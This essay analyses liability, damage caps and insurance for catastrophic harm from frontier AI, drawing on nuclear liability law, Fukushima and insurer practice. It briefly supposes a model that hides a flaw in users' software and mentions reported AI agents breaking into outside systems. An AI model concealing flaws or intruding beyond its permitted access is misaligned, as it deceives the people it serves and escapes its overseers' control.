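The nuclear treaties count their long deadlines from the accident. The EU directive gives a victim three years from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. It also sets a final deadline of 10 years from the date the product went on sale or into service, or 25 years from that date for injuries that are slow to appear.

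That starting point is awkward for software that changes constantly. A minor update does not affect the final deadline, but a substantial modification creates a new product with a new ten-year period. The recitals of the EU directive apply this even to changes that an AI system makes through continuous learning. Suppose a model goes on sale in January 2027 and causes a fire that destroys a house in January 2036. If all its updates were minor, the family has one year left to sue. If the developer changed it substantially in 2034, the family has until 2044, subject to the three-year limit. The parties would then have to argue about the history of a model that the developer may have altered every few weeks. Copies raise a similar problem, because the directive does not specify whether each download of the same program is a separate product.

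The ARCH bill avoids most of this for models the developer keeps under its control. Victims have six years from when they discovered the injury, or reasonably should have, with no final deadline. This helps someone who discovers in 2040 that a model hid a flaw in their software in 2028, but insurers would have to hold reserves indefinitely. The bill's five-year limit for published weights seems short, since people can still misuse old copies.

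For models that a developer runs itself, the date of the damage is a better starting point for the time limit. It makes the update history irrelevant, and it is fair because the developer can withdraw an old model at any time. It is also better than the date of the model's action, which may come years before anyone suffers a loss. Published weights need a limit that runs from release, because the developer no longer controls them. Each new version should have its own period, and copying an old version should not restart that version's period.

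### An outage in three countries

In March 2032 an intruder uses a model on a developer's online service to attack the software that controls a shared power grid. The power fails for three days in countries A, B and C. Assume that one court hears all the claims and that the convention's threshold is met. A sample clause on damage might read:

> The developer shall compensate for death, injury and property damage, and for income lost as a result. It shall also pay the reasonable cost of restoring data or the environment, and the cost of reasonable precautions against a grave and imminent threat. If a service fails, the developer shall compensate its direct customers for income they lose after the first 24 hours.

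Forty people die and 200 are injured in country A, a metal smelter is ruined in country B, and most of the loss in country C is income. The last column shows which losses the EU directive would cover if the victims could prove a defect.

| Loss | Amount (€ million) | Sample clause | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: deaths and injuries | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| A: household property | 20 | 20 | 20 |
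| B: smelter, including €100 million of lost sales | 700 | 700 | 0 |
| C: income of businesses without power | 600 | 400 | 0 |
| C: income of their suppliers | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| C: restoring hospital records | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| C: railway that stopped trains after a warning | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 1,750 | 1,250 | 100 |

The outage would fall short of the ARCH bill's numerical thresholds, and a grid outside the United States might not satisfy its infrastructure test.

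A sample clause on causation might read:

> The developer shall pay in full if the damage would probably not have happened without its model. If the probability of this is between 10 and 50 per cent, the developer shall pay that percentage of the full amount. If it has not kept or disclosed the required logs, the court shall presume full causation unless the developer proves otherwise.

According to the logs, the model wrote two of the five programs the intruder used. The court puts the chance that the attack would have failed without those two programs at 40 per cent, so the developer owes 40 per cent of €1.25 billion, or €500 million. Without its logs, the developer would probably owe the full amount, and that €750 million difference gives it a reason to keep them. Under the clause, developers pay somewhat more than their statistical share, because they owe full damages when the probability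 is above 50 per cent, but victims are never worse off than under the ordinary standard of proof.

On time limits, the clause might read:

> A claim lapses three years after the victim knew or should have known of both the damage and the liable developer. It lapses no later than 10 years after the damage occurred, or 30 years for injury. If the developer published the model's weights, the damage must occur within 10 years of that version's release.

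In June 2036 the hospital in country C discovers that the outage also corrupted its archive of scans. It has until June 2039 to claim, however often the developer has updated the model since the attack.

If the intruder had instead used weights that the developer published in January 2027, the ARCH bill's five-year period would have expired two months before the attack, but the sample clause would still cover the damage. If another company had altered those weights and published its own version in 2030, a treaty that also made that company liable would give it a separate period ending in 2040. The original developer's period would still end in January 2037.

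## Setting a cap: moral hazard and public money

Once a treaty has named the liable party and the losses it covers, it has to set the most that party can owe. Economists object to any cap below the full damage because it creates moral hazard: a firm that pays for only part of the harm it causes will take less care to prevent it. The firm will also price its product too low, because somebody else carries the rest of the risk. Supporters of caps reply that every firm's liability is limited anyway, since it cannot pay more than it owns. Which side is right depends on how the cap compares with the firm's assets.

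### Assets as a cap

Suppose a company's plant has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, and spending $200 million on safety would cut that chance to 0.5 per cent. A firm that would bear the whole loss spends the money, because its expected loss falls by $500 million. A firm with $10 billion of assets does not, because it can lose only $10 billion, so halving the risk cuts its expected loss by only $50 million.

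*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they could cause. A legal cap of $60 billion would change nothing for a company with $10 billion in assets. But a company worth $80 billion would spend $200 million on precautions under unlimited liability, because they would reduce its expected losses by $400 million, and would not spend it under a cap of $10 billion. The argument that assets limit liability anyway therefore holds only when the cap is higher than the firm's assets.

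Some companies can pay a great deal. Dobbins (2019), in *Promise, Peril, and Procedure*, notes that BP agreed to a $20.8 billion settlement over the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. That is more than the whole American nuclear industry would owe the public after a reactor accident.

Shavell notes that a firm with few assets may take too little care and may also enter a business it should stay out of. The plant in the example costs society at least $700 million in safety spending and remaining expected damage. The company with $10 billion skips the safety spending and counts only $100 million of expected liability, so it would build a plant that earned it $300 million.

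Strict liability has much in its favour, but it makes the shortage of care worse. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes proper care owes nothing, so spending the $200 million would free it from liability altogether. In the example, any firm with more than $20 billion would gain by spending it. Under strict liability, the same spending only halves the chance of having to pay, so a firm needs more than $40 billion for it to be worthwhile.

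### When compulsory insurance helps

A company that could cause more damage than it can pay for will not buy much insurance by choice, so the law has to make it insure. If the company has $10 billion and insures against a $100 billion loss, nine-tenths of the premium pays for damage that it would never have had to cover.

If the law requires $60 billion of cover and caps liability at that amount, a premium that matches the risk will be $600 million without the safety spending and $300 million with it. The company will now spend the $200 million on safety because doing so saves it $300 million in premiums.

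This depends on the insurer noticing whether the company spends on safety. If the premium is the same either way, the company gains nothing from the spending, because the insurer pays for any accident. The company's incentive to spend falls from $50 million to zero. Shavell gives the example of a utility worth $200 million that must insure its nuclear plant for $1 billion. The utility might spend less on inspections and staff training if these did not affect its premium, whereas without insurance it would at least have its own $200 million at risk.

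Even a flat premium can improve the decision about whether to build at all. A company that must pay $600 million for insurance will not build a plant that would earn it $300 million.

The alternative is to require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that this can work better than insurance when insurers cannot observe how careful a firm is, because the firm's own money stays at risk. But the requirement shuts out firms that could have afforded a premium reflecting the harm they were likely to cause. In the example, the minimum would have to be at least $40 billion, which would leave very few companies in the business.

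### The American scheme today

Congress has extended the Price-Anderson Act to the end of 2065. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every owner in the pool pays a retrospective premium of up to about $158 million per reactor. The pool's 95 reactors can add about $15 billion in total. A possible 5 per cent surcharge would bring the total coverage to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

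After a $10 billion accident, the insurers would pay the first $500 million and the owners would divide the other $9.5 billion equally, at $100 million per reactor. An owner whose only reactor caused the accident would pay $100 million, or 1 per cent of the damage, however much the company is worth. A careful owner with one reactor elsewhere would pay the same amount.

No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the money would take five years. The Congressional Research Service warns that this limit could slow payments to victims. Faure and Vanden Borre expect the regulator to advance the money and collect it from the owners later.

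Above the cap, Congress has promised to do whatever it decides is necessary to compensate the public fully, but the Act does not specify where the money would come from. This political promise may be worth a lot to victims after a disaster, but they cannot enforce it in court.

Public money also still covers some liability below the cap. Reactors smaller than 100 megawatts do not belong to the retrospective pool, and total liability for an accident at one is limited to $560 million. A plant with six 77-megawatt units would need a single insurance policy of at most $74 million, and the federal government would pay the remaining $486 million or more. Congress made a similar arrangement for large reactors in 1957.

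Nobody has yet had to pay a retrospective premium to accident victims. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal costs, out of $140 million then available. They quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes and replaced the lost wages of more than 600 people and families, but the last of the litigation didn't end until 2003. This is a good record for a moderate accident, but it is little evidence of how the upper layer would perform.

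### How large is the subsidy?

The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* (2008) defines the subsidy from a liability cap as the difference between the premium for full cover and the premium for cover up to the cap. Estimates of that difference vary about fiftyfold.

Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell produced the best-known high estimate of the subsidy from the liability cap in 1990. They extrapolated from the premiums owners paid for the insured part of the risk to the uninsured part, and got up to $33 million per reactor per year in 2001 dollars. Grist quotes a similar federal estimate of about $30 million in 1991 dollars. In 1998, Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance arrangements, and that correcting the error cut their estimate to roughly a tenth.

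Heyes later disowned both results. In Regulation (2002), he called them unreliable at best because the method assumes that someone at the insurer knows the true odds of a disaster and has priced them correctly. He wrote that no such person exists and described the problem as one of "symmetric ignorance".

The Congressional Budget Office based its estimate on engineering studies of accident risk rather than on insurance premiums. The estimate was about $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1 per cent of the cost of electricity from a new plant. It is hard to see how the office reached this figure, because it describes a $500 billion accident that happens three times in 100 million years, which works out at only $15,000 a year.

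Most of the disagreement comes from small differences in the assumed odds of an accident. If an accident did $500 billion of damage, about $480 billion would lie above today's cap. At odds of one in 10,000 per reactor per year, insuring that gap would cost $48 million a year for each reactor. At one in a million, it would cost $480,000. Both odds are too small to check against the record of 95 American reactors, so the evidence doesn't support a precise estimate of the subsidy. Gillespie and colleagues, in a 2016 study for the Energy Department that Dobbins quotes, called it "potentially substantial, although highly uncertain".

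The estimates also measure something slightly different from the effect of the cap, because they compare the present scheme with full insurance, which no insurer sells. If Congress repealed the limit, a utility worth $30 billion still could not pay for $500 billion of damage, and most of the supposed subsidy would remain. But the company's own stake would rise from about $166 million per reactor to everything it owns. That stake matters more for safety than the estimated subsidy does, and it does not depend on anyone's guess about the odds of an accident.

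The industry could have reason to lobby for the cap even if the subsidy is small, because investors may refuse to risk losing a whole company even when the chance is tiny and the expected cost is small. The lobbying therefore does not imply a large subsidy, although Heyes thinks it suggests one. By the budget office's arithmetic, even a subsidy of $30 million a year would equal only about 5 per cent of a new plant's costs.

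### What insurers and INPO did for safety

In theory, premiums replace the incentive that a cap removes. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the $500 million policies, does adjust its premiums. It told Faure and Vanden Borre in 2007 that it rated each reactor's performance in twelve areas, and that a rating could lower the premium by 20 per cent or raise it by 30 per cent.

But the premiums are small. A site with one reactor paid an average of about $1.1 million in 2025, so with the same range of adjustments, the worst plant would pay roughly $550,000 a year more than the best. No owner would carry out a major safety upgrade to save that much. The pool also has no competitors, which Faure and Vanden Borre think gives it less incentive to price each plant accurately.

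Owners have a much larger stake in their own plants. Three Mile Island cost $1 billion to $2 billion, according to an engineering society's estimate cited by Dobbins, and the biggest item was the lost reactor. Payments to the public were a small fraction of that. The regulator responded by requiring owners to insure against the cost of cleaning up their own sites, and the minimum coverage is now $1.06 billion.

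The only provider of this insurance is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company that the reactor owners set up. By 2006 it offered up to $2.75 billion of property cover per accident, while the compulsory policy for harm to the public covered $300 million. The members pay for each other's losses, so they have a reason to watch each other. They also understand reactors better than an ordinary insurer does.

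The owners also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams, including staff from other utilities, to inspect and grade each plant. Company chiefs see how their plants compare, and NEIL considers the grades when it sets premiums. NEIL's premiums are the closest the industry has come to premiums that reflect how careful an operator is, including in training and management, which Shavell thought insurers would struggle to observe.

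The owners probably created INPO because they feared public hostility and new regulation, not because the retrospective premiums made every owner pay for the worst one's accident. Congress introduced the premiums in 1975, but the owners created INPO only after an accident had threatened the future of the whole industry, when they had much more to lose than a premium. The regulator also tightened its own rules after 1979, so nobody can say with much confidence how far INPO or the insurers improved safety.

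### Fukushima: liability without a limit

Japan puts no limit on a nuclear operator's liability. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactors melted down. TEPCO owed compensation for all the damage but had far too little money to pay it.

TEPCO had paid about ¥11.55 trillion by 25 April 2025, according to its *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025). Around ¥3.5 trillion went to individuals and ¥447 billion to people who had left their homes voluntarily. The remaining ¥7.4 trillion went mainly to businesses and included the cost of decontamination.

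The money arranged before the accident covered hardly any of this. TEPCO received ¥188.9 billion under an indemnity contract with the government, or 1.6 per cent of what it has paid. Nearly all the rest came from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation, a state-backed body that Japan created after the accident to keep TEPCO solvent. It had given the company ¥11.48 trillion by April 2026, according to TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation*. If the state had let TEPCO go bankrupt, victims would have had to compete with its other creditors for its remaining assets.

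TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators are supposed to pay this money back through annual contributions, and the state also plans to sell its shares in TEPCO. Japan's Board of Audit calculated in November 2026 that the state would recover the money in fiscal 2050 at the earliest, or 15 years later if the share price stays where it is, according to 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026). Taxpayers bear the financing cost until then.

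The courts have kept legal responsibility with TEPCO. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2022 that the state was not liable for the accident, and another group of evacuees settled with the company in August 2026, according to The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026). Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reports that TEPCO lost another damages case that October. More than 22,600 people were still living away from their homes in May 2026.

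Fukushima supports the claim that a company's assets cap its liability, since the unlimited rule could not make TEPCO pay money it did not have. But the rule still helped victims because their claims did not end at a fixed sum, so the government had to find a way to pay them in full and a company to recover the money from. American law would limit liability to $47.8 billion for a similar accident at three reactors. The Congressional Research Service estimates that Fukushima caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, so American victims would have had to ask Congress for nearly half of their compensation.

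The effect on care is harder to judge, because one accident cannot show whether unlimited liability had made TEPCO more careful than a cap would have. The rescue may have weakened other utilities' incentive to take care, since any utility that supplies a capital city can now expect the state to rescue it too. If a government wants unlimited liability to deter carelessness, it has to make sure that shareholders lose their money even when the company survives.

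### Who should pay above the operator's share

When the state pays for the upper layers of compensation without charging operators, as in the Brussels Supplementary Convention, the money is reliable, but the operator has no reason to take more care and the price of electricity leaves out part of the risk. A state can charge a fee, as the United States did for its original $500 million indemnity, but that fee, about $90,000 a year for a large reactor, was based on the reactor's size and not its safety record. Faure and Vanden Borre doubt that a government could price the risk as well as an insurer or a mutual. A right to recover the money from a careless operator, which the Convention on Supplementary Compensation allows, is simpler than a fee and probably improves safety more.

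Making the rest of the industry pay keeps the cost away from taxpayers and gives competitors a reason to care about each other's standards. With retrospective premiums, nobody has to estimate the odds in advance, a considerable advantage when estimates differ as much as those of the Price-Anderson subsidy. But the owners pay nothing until an accident happens. *How the Price-Anderson Act Failed the Nuclear Industry*, a 1990 law journal note, objects that the industry's costs therefore do not reflect its risks. Some owners may also be unable to pay when the bill arrives. The insurance pool asks parent companies for guarantees, but has promised to advance only up to $30 million if owners default.

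Customers can pay too, either directly, as oil receivers do after a tanker spill, or through a levy that regulators let utilities add to electricity bills. This makes a dangerous product more expensive, so people buy less of it. But it does nothing to make the operator careful, since customers of careful and careless firms pay at the same rate. An industry layer has the same weakness if every firm can pass its share on to customers.

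For a new treaty, the industry layer is the best starting point, but the firm that caused the accident should pay more than an equal share. In the $10 billion reactor accident, the responsible owner could pay the first $1 billion above the insurance. Its share would rise from $100 million to $1 billion, and the other 94 shares would fall to about $90 million each. The cap on the responsible owner's share should depend on what it can afford. Setting the cap far below a company's assets, whether it runs reactors or trains frontier AI models, removes an incentive to prevent accidents that the public could keep at no cost.

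## Insuring catastrophic harm from frontier AI

Developers can share losses that exceed their insurance only if someone sells them that insurance. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had called on governments to require AI companies to carry insurance like that of nuclear operators. It is harder for a legislature to make insurers offer such cover than to make companies buy it.

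### Is the risk insurable?

Insurers prefer risks with a long record of losses, many policyholders whose accidents are unconnected, a limit on what one event can cost, and conduct the insurer can check. Unlike house fires, which fit this description fairly well, frontier AI fits it badly.

Insurers have no record of catastrophic AI losses from which to calculate a premium, but they can model how an accident would unfold, as they do for hurricanes and reactors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) describes a case where this seems to have worked. In 1981 researchers inferred from American nuclear premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of reactor operation. A government study had estimated once in 20,000 years, and a 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' estimate more accurate. But premiums include a margin for uncertainty, which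 may be the main reason the insurers' estimate was closer. Accident modeling may also be harder for frontier AI, because a developer may replace its best AI model within months, while reactor designs last for decades.

Insurers have done worse with dangers they had not foreseen. Before September 2001, American commercial policies typically covered terrorism at no extra charge, and the attacks that month cost insurers $32.5 billion. During the COVID-19 pandemic, life insurers coped fairly well because they had modelled epidemics for years, but business interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns and took heavy losses. People have already described many possible AI disasters in detail, so an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, at least, should not surprise insurers.

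The lack of independence is a more serious problem. Suppose 1,000 companies each face a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $10 million, so that expected losses are $100 million a year. If the accidents are independent, an insurer with $200 million can pay every claim in all but one or two years in a thousand. If all the companies use the same model and a single flaw causes losses at all of them at once, expected losses are still $100 million, but there is now a 1 per cent chance each year of a $10 billion bill, of which the same insurer could pay 2 per cent.

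Cyber insurers already face this danger with shared software. The NotPetya attack in 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, and a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 cost them up to $1.5 billion. Neither disrupted the market, which Trout takes as a sign of good pricing. Low policy limits and broad exclusions probably helped as much, but they also leave most of the damage uninsured. One 2023 estimate put insured American losses from a once-in-250-years cyber event at $30 billion, while a Lloyd's scenario from the same year put the wider cost to the American economy at $1.1 trillion over five years.

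The developers' fortunes are also linked. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors about a serious incident involving any frontier AI, even one its own models did not cause. An industry pool might therefore have to collect money from its members just when all of them are in trouble.

A policy limit caps what an insurer pays on a developer's policy, but the same insurer may also cover the victims' buildings and lost business. If an AI system caused a blackout, the insurer could face claims on all of these policies, including ones that never mention AI. It therefore can't measure its exposure by adding up the limits on its AI policies.

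Insurers have difficulty checking a developer's conduct because most people who understand frontier models work for the developers. An insurer can see how large a developer is and which industries buy its models, but it can't easily judge whether a test for dangerous behaviour was any good. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two scholars whom Trout cites, expect premiums to depend on crude measures of this kind. Such premiums would make rapid expansion more expensive without rewarding a careful developer. Better access could help. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its employees. An insurer could demand the same before agreeing to cover a developer.

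Insurance may also fail to cover claims made long after an accident. An occurrence policy covers accidents that happen during its term, whenever victims claim, while a claims-made policy covers only claims made during its term. Insurers have good reason to prefer claims-made policies, because the occurrence policies common in the mid-twentieth century left them paying for asbestos exposures decades later. But if a treaty gives injured people 30 years to sue, a claims-made policy may have lapsed and the developer may have closed before some of them fall ill. The treaty should require occurrence cover or make the state pay late claims.

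### What insurers sell in 2026

AI developers typically hold three relevant kinds of insurance. General liability policies cover injury and property damage, technology errors and omissions policies cover clients' losses from faulty work, and cyber policies cover some security breaches. Few of these policies mention AI, but courts tend to interpret unclear wording in the policyholder's favour. In 2025, brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as losses from chatbots giving false answers.

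That is changing as insurers remove AI from general policies. In late 2025 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, was preparing general liability exclusions for generative AI. Other insurers have begun to sell policies that explicitly cover AI, and Tran notes that major companies are piloting policies for losses from chatbots' false statements. Separating AI cover from general policies should help insurers know how much AI risk they hold.

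Neither kind of policy would cover much of the harm from a catastrophe. Trout reports that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Insurers would therefore probably owe nothing if a developer's AI assistant blacked out parts of two countries. The policies also limit payment for any single error, so a developer with a $5 million limit facing 50 lawsuits over the same mistake collects $5 million in total.

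Trout concluded in 2025, after conversations with insurers, that a few might cover catastrophic AI risk up to a few hundred million dollars. They would charge 6 to 10 per cent of the limit each year, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 per cent for typical cyber cover. A $300 million policy would therefore cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Trout expected nobody to sell cover much above $500 million. These figures come from informal conversations with unnamed people and predate the 2026 disclosures that AI agents had broken into outside systems.

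Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its share sale, is the clearest statement so far from a developer. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic warns that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable danger in such a filing, and Anthropic's list runs to 93 pages. The warning is not a measured estimate, though it is consistent with what insurers told Trout.

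*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that insurance for its directors and officers is becoming more expensive. The company has also given uncapped indemnities, so other businesses could compete with disaster victims for its money. Copyright is a familiar kind of claim, and if insurance fell short there, treaty drafters shouldn't assume that it would cover a much larger and less familiar loss.

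For the largest developers, finding an insurer willing to sell cover is a bigger obstacle than the price. At an annual premium of 10 per cent of the limit, $1 billion of cover would cost $100 million, or about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue for the first half of 2026.

### Is a trillion-dollar company judgment-proof?

In mid-2025 Trout asked which developers could pay an unexpected $20 billion, roughly the most insurance any company can buy. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, several start-ups could not, and Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion, was a doubtful case.

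Anthropic is now in a much stronger financial position. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it had $131 billion on hand, so a $20 billion judgment would take about 15 per cent of that. The Associated Press put its value at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026).

Victims can't count on a developer's market value to cover their losses. That value reflects the profits investors expect, and the company can turn it into compensation only by selling more shares or borrowing. Suppose a developer with $131 billion on hand owes victims $400 billion. It might raise the other $269 billion while investors value it at $1.75 trillion, but it couldn't if the disaster had cut that value by 90 per cent, to $175 billion. A large fall would be likely, because governments might order the developer to withdraw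 its models, and customers might leave even without such an order.

Victims would have to compete with other creditors for the money. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion. A bankrupt developer might have $131 billion left and owe victims $100 billion and computing suppliers $300 billion for broken contracts. If all of them ranked equally, each would recover about 33 per cent of what they were owed, so victims would receive about $33 billion. They would be paid in full if their claims came first. A treaty could give them that priority at no public cost, though suppliers might charge developers more for the extra risk.

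A fall in the share price hurts the owners even if victims collect nothing, so a company worth over a trillion dollars has a strong reason to avoid a disaster, and one billion dollars of insurance would do little to weaken it. But if a disaster would already destroy the company, its owners have no financial reason to pay for precautions that help only in a worse one.

Trout concludes that judgment-proofness is not the industry's main problem. Developers are racing for market share, the benefits of safety research go partly to competitors, and founders tend to be overconfident. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep even $80 billion in cash for accidents. That guess is plausible, and it also counts against relying on premiums, since a company that doesn't respond to having to set aside $80 billion will not change its behavior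 over a $100 million premium. For insurance to make these companies safer, insurers would have to inspect them and impose conditions.

### Would insurers make developers safer?

Trout's 2024 proposal gives a reason to expect insurers to help prevent catastrophes. No single company could cover a catastrophe, so insurers would have to pool their money in one body without competitors. No other insurer could then copy the pool's safety research or lure away clients it had made safer. Because claims would be rare, the pool would have to study how accidents could happen and inspect developers instead of waiting for claims data. It would also have a reason to lobby for stricter regulation, which would reduce its losses.

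In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), the American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more sceptical about insurance in general. Monitoring is expensive, clients may resent it, and competitors can benefit from an insurer's safety work without paying for it. An insurer may even be liable for bad safety advice. They also reject the common claim that insurers use deductibles to keep clients careful, because in their view a deductible is just the uninsured part of a loss. They do accept that specialised insurers and mutuals, which belong to their policyholders, can reduce losses.

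In 2024 Trout thought that none of the usual obstacles applied to catastrophic AI risk. The December 2025 paper attaches more conditions. A monopoly insurer solves the problem of competitors but creates another problem when liability depends on fault. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry saves money if standards stay low. It will help the worst developer catch up, but may resist a safety method that would make every other client look negligent. Strict liability removes this incentive because it doesn't depend on negligence.

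A liability insurer can also save money by making claims harder to prove. Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers hire lawyers who help clients hide damaging information. Strict liability makes evidence of carelessness less important. If the law also presumed causation when a developer failed to keep logs, the insurer would have a reason to make its clients keep them.

Trout recommends a narrow but demanding mandate:

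- it would apply only to the few leading developers and to named kinds of catastrophe;
- each developer would need cover of perhaps $2 billion or more, with no exclusion for infrastructure failures or weapons of mass destruction;
- the insurer would need a high credit rating, and could not be a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company.

The ban on captives matters because the largest technology companies already own them. A captive would move money within the company without outside inspection. Trout expects a broader mandate with limits of about $100 million to do little good, since insurers would compete on price, exclude the worst losses and learn about the rest only as claims came in.

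Nobody sells $2 billion of this cover today. Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers form a joint association if they refused. Otherwise the mandate could halt AI development because developers couldn't find an insurer. Trout considers that a bad outcome, but people who think the models are too dangerous to build may disagree.

Nuclear power is an encouraging precedent for inspection by insurers. American Nuclear Insurers, an insurance pool, employs engineers, and its ratings of plants broadly agree with those of the regulator and the industry's own inspectors at INPO. But the pool's maximum cover, adjusted for inflation, is not much higher than in 1957, which is less encouraging about how much insurers can cover.

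An AI mutual would also start from a weaker position than the nuclear one. American utilities mostly served separate areas, so they could share their methods without losing customers. AI developers compete directly and guard their training methods. There are also far fewer of them. If six developers each bought $2 billion of cover for a premium of 10 per cent of the limit, the mutual would collect $1.2 billion in its first year, too little to pay one full claim. It would need reinsurance or the right to demand more money from its members.

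A mutual could also abuse its position. If the law requires insurance and the mutual is the only insurer, it can shut a developer down by refusing cover, and its owners might be that developer's rivals. A public regulator should hear appeals against refusals. With that safeguard, the mutual would be a useful second inspector, but governments should not let it replace their own inspectors. Most of the evidence that insurers reduce serious accidents comes from hazards such as leaking storage tanks, which are much easier to inspect than an AI model.

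### A $30 billion loss

Suppose six developers belong to a compensation scheme. Insurers pay the first $1 billion of a loss, each developer then pays up to $2 billion, and governments pay up to another $10 billion. After a $30 billion accident, the scheme supplies:

1 + (6 × 2) + 10 = $23 billion

If victims share this in proportion to their losses, each recovers 77 per cent of what they lost. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the scheme or the accident at a time.

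| Case | Insurers ($ billion) | Developers ($ billion) | Governments ($ billion) | Share of loss paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scheme | 1 | 12 | 10 | 77% |
| Insurers will cover only $500 million | 0.5 | 12 | 10 | 75% |
| Two developers cannot pay | 1 | 8 | 10 | 63% |
| No public money | 1 | 12 | 0 | 43% |
| Responsible developer pays up to $9 billion | 1 | 19 | 10 | 100% |
| Responsible developer pays up to $19 billion | 1 | 29 | 0 | 100% |
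| Loss is $100 billion | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23% |

Halving the insurance makes almost no difference to the victims, because total compensation depends much more on what developers and governments pay. In a scheme of this size, insurance mainly helps by paying the first claims quickly and giving an outside inspector a reason to look at the developer.

Changing the responsible developer's share would help most. If the developer pays up to $19 billion, victims recover in full without any public money. That is about 15 per cent of what Anthropic had on hand, but it would bankrupt many smaller companies. The treaty could set each developer's maximum by its size, with public money covering the difference when a small company causes the accident. The $2 billion contribution could also vary by size, since Alphabet could easily afford an amount that could ruin a start-up whose own models had worked properly.

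### When the state reinsures

The public layer could be reinsurance, under which a government repays insurers for part of a very large loss. The United States does this for terrorism. After the 2001 attacks, insurers excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply, and the premium per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and provides federal help with very large losses.

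Under the 2019 renewal, an insurer first pays losses equal to 20 per cent of its annual premiums in the relevant lines of business. The government then pays 80 per cent of the rest, within an overall annual limit of $100 billion. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and $5 billion of claims would pay $200 million plus a fifth of the remaining $4.8 billion, or $1.16 billion in total, and the government would pay the other $3.84 billion. The government charges nothing in advance but can recover money later through a surcharge on policyholders.

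The scheme would need two changes for AI. It helps businesses that have bought insurance, but insurers covered only around two-fifths of the roughly $80 billion of damage from the 2001 attacks. An AI scheme should instead reinsure the developer's liability policy, so that victims without their own insurance can benefit. It would also need to guard against greater moral hazard. Cheap reinsurance makes few owners of office towers careless, because they can do little to stop a terrorist, but a developer has much more control over whether its model causes a disaster.

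A government could reduce the moral hazard by charging developers for the reinsurance, but it would have to guess the odds of a disaster to set the price. Trout suggests that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, might help estimate those odds, but concedes that they need considerable work.

The state could avoid the guess by lending the money, paying victims at once and collecting from the developers afterwards. Spread over ten years without interest, $10 billion comes to about $167 million a year for each of the six developers. The state would still bear the loss if several of them failed, but otherwise it would speed up compensation without subsidizing the developers.

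*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act that would also cover AI in health care and self-driving vehicles. This seems too broad, because most accidents in those fields would be small enough for private insurers, who will learn to price them as claims arrive. Tran questions whether taxpayers should support private AI risks at all when AI, unlike vaccines, does not clearly provide a public good. This is a strong objection to free or underpriced reinsurance, but a weaker one to a loan that the industry must repay.

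### Losses that no fund could pay

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Even catastrophes far short of extinction could cause losses too large to compensate. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, which must also cover claims on every other policy they have sold. The $23 billion scheme would cover less than a quarter of one per cent of a $10 trillion loss.

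Trout would still have governments charge developers a premium for disasters that nobody could compensate for. The premium would work as a tax on dangerous activity, and governments could spend the proceeds on safety. It has the same weakness as Weil's punitive damages, because somebody must estimate the odds of an unprecedented event, but the advantage that developers would pay before anything went wrong.

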